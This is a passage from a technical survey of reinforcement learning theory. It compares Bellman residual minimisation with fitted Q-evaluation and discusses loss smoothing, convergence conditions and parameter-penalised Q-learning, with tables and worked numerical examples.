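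Fujimoto and colleagues tested both effects on five simulated robots. They compared direct residual minimisation with fitted Q-evaluation, which, like DQN, repeatedly fits a network to targets from a fixed copy of that network. The simulators and the policy being evaluated were deterministic, so the double-sample problem could not affect the results. The table shows results for two of the robots. Value errors are relative to the average true value, and "noisy" means that the data-collecting policy took a random action half the time and added noise to its other actions.

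| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: squared residual | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted evaluation: squared residual | Fitted evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, policy's own data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, policy's own data | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

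Residual minimisation reached smaller residuals with noisy data than with the policy's own data, but its values were much less accurate. Fitted evaluation was more accurate than residual minimisation on every off-policy dataset for all five robots, although its squared residuals were about 5 to 7,000 times as large.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge some of the objection's limits. On data from the policy being evaluated, the average value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average size of the residual. The two were also strongly correlated for a given method. So the residual can be a usable objective on such data, though it is a poor way to compare methods.

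The contraction bound also still holds. If the residual is at most ε at every state and action, every value is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true value. The example with missing data is consistent with this bound, because the residual at s₁ is 1 but never enters the loss. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that matter, a condition that is hard to meet when γ is close to 1 and the state space is large.

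Fitted methods also depend on assumptions. Fitted evaluation copes with missing data only if the network generalises well while it is still learning. As the 6γ/5 example shows, it can diverge even with unlimited data and an approximator that can represent the true values. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) cites this instability as a reason to minimise the residual instead. However, residual minimisation may converge to inaccurate values, and fitted methods did better in the robot experiments.

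### The shape of the loss

*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) studies the loss itself, with and without smoothing. It assumes known transition probabilities, weights every state-action pair equally and uses Q-values that are linear in the parameters. Neither the double-sample problem nor missing data arises in this setting.

| | Ordinary maximum | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
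| Shape of the loss | Quadratic pieces that meet at kinks; not convex | Smooth; not convex |
| Gradient descent with linear approximation | Every limit point is stationary, if each step uses a special direction and a search for the step size | The gradient goes to zero with a small constant step size |
| Gradient descent in a table | Converges to Q∗, with no stated rate | Converges geometrically to the smoothed solution |

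The tabular results hold because the gradient is the vector of residuals multiplied by an invertible matrix, so it is zero only if every residual is zero. The same is true of the generalised gradient, which replaces the ordinary one at kinks in the unsmoothed loss. The loss is not convex, but every local minimum is a global minimum. Value iteration still converges faster than residual minimisation with the ordinary maximum, so the method is appealing mainly for function approximation.

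With fewer parameters than table entries, the gradient can be zero when the residuals are not. Take one state with two actions that both cost 1 and lead back to the same state, with γ = 0.9. Let the approximator give the actions the values θ and −θ. With the ordinary maximum, half the sum of the squared residuals is

(0.9|θ| − 1)² + θ²

This has two minima, at θ = 0.50 and θ = −0.50, and a sharp peak between them at 0. Log-sum-exp rounds off the peak, but both minima remain until the temperature λ reaches about 0.58, above which they merge into a single minimum at 0. No value of θ is accurate here, since both actions are truly worth −10.

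Residual minimisation nevertheless always has a stationary point, whereas Q-learning may not. In the earlier example with states x and y, no θ was consistent with the maximum, and the average Q-learning update increased θ forever. With the same data, the squared residual has its minimum at θ = 0. The values stay bounded, but state x gets a value of 0 when its true value is 1. A fit to the true values with the same weights would have given 0.92.

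Lee and Yang's general accuracy guarantee is correspondingly loose. With N state-action pairs, the error of the best parameters is at most (1 + γ)√N/(1 − γ) times the distance between Q∗ and the closest values the approximator can represent. That factor is 38 for the four engine entries at γ = 0.9 and 19,900 for 10,000 entries at γ = 0.99. The same bound holds for the smoothed version, with the smoothed solution in place of Q∗.

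### When gradient descent finds the best solution

With very flexible approximators, the smoothed loss regains some of the useful properties it has with a table. Kang and colleagues showed that the smoothed squared residual can satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant times the gap between the loss and its minimum. Such a loss may be non-convex, but all its stationary points are global minima. Lee and Yang found that the smoothed loss for a table also satisfies this condition within any bounded region.

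Kang and colleagues use the result for the reverse problem of inferring unknown rewards from recorded choices. Their loss combines the residual with a measure of how well the Boltzmann policy predicts the choices. They prove that alternating gradient steps, similar to SBEED's, find the true Q-values with an error that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. In simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem, including one with a very large state space, their method matched or beat existing ones.

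SBEED's bound on the sampling error can be improved under similar conditions. Kang and Jang (2025) prove in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* that with n samples and T gradient steps, the squared residual exceeds the best achievable one by an amount of order 1/n + 1/T. Halving the sampling term requires twice as much data, compared with four times as much under SBEED's 1/√n rate. The new bound also applies to the output of the gradient steps, while SBEED's sampling bound applies to the exact minimiser for the dataset.

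This approach requires stronger assumptions. The proof that neural networks meet the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the networks to be very wide. The necessary width grows in proportion to the number of samples and with a high power of the distance the weights may move during training (the 14th power for a network of depth three). The auxiliary network must also be able to represent the average next value. Otherwise, the algorithm minimises something smaller than the true squared residual.

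Kang and Jang checked the rate on a problem with five states and three actions, using networks with only 8 to 32 hidden units. The excess residual fell almost exactly as 1/n as the number of samples n rose from 200 to 6,400. This suggests that the rate can hold for much narrower networks than the proof requires, though a problem with only 15 state-action pairs is close to the tabular case. They add that a guarantee about the residual becomes a guarantee about the policy only if the data have sufficient coverage, so missing data remain a problem.

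### Penalising the parameters instead

Another way to obtain convergence keeps the maximum and penalises large parameters. For a linear approximator with features φ(s, a), *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) gives the update of regularised Q-learning as

θ ← θ + α [ φ(s, a) × (target − Q(s, a)) − κθ ]

where the target is the usual one and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term pulls the parameters towards zero at every step. This is a different kind of regularisation from the entropy bonus, which acts on the policy and does nothing in a problem with one action.

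The parameter penalty does help there. In the two-state example with equal weights of 1/2, a refit with the penalty multiplies w by

3γ / (2.5 + κ)

Without the penalty, the factor is 6γ/5. At γ = 0.9, any κ above 0.2 brings the factor below 1, so w converges to 0.

The penalty also introduces its own bias, separate from overestimation and smoothing bias. This bias does not appear in the two-state example because the true values there are zero. Suppose instead that a single state earns a reward of 1 per step forever, with γ = 0.9 and θ as its estimated value. The solution is θ = 1/(0.1 + κ). The correct value is 10, but the solution is 5 when κ = 0.1 and 0.48 when κ = 2.

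A penalty of that size is plausible. In *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning*, Yang, Lim and Lee (2026) show that refitting with the penalty is a contraction when κ is large enough. If the absolute values of the features for each state-action pair sum to at most 1, any κ above 2 suffices, though smaller values often work. Their algorithm holds the targets fixed while it minimises the penalised loss, then updates the targets and repeats. They prove that it converges at a known rate, even with data from a single run of experience, and give examples in which learning fails without the penalty or without the periodic updates.

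When the penalty is too weak, learning with fixed targets can diverge even though the averaged update converges. Lee and Lim add a penalty of κ = 1 to their example with features 1 and −10. Complete refits to fixed targets still multiply the parameter by −2.7 each time and diverge, while the averaged update with a step size of 0.1 multiplies it by −0.1 and converges quickly. In this example, refits are stable only when κ exceeds 6.02.
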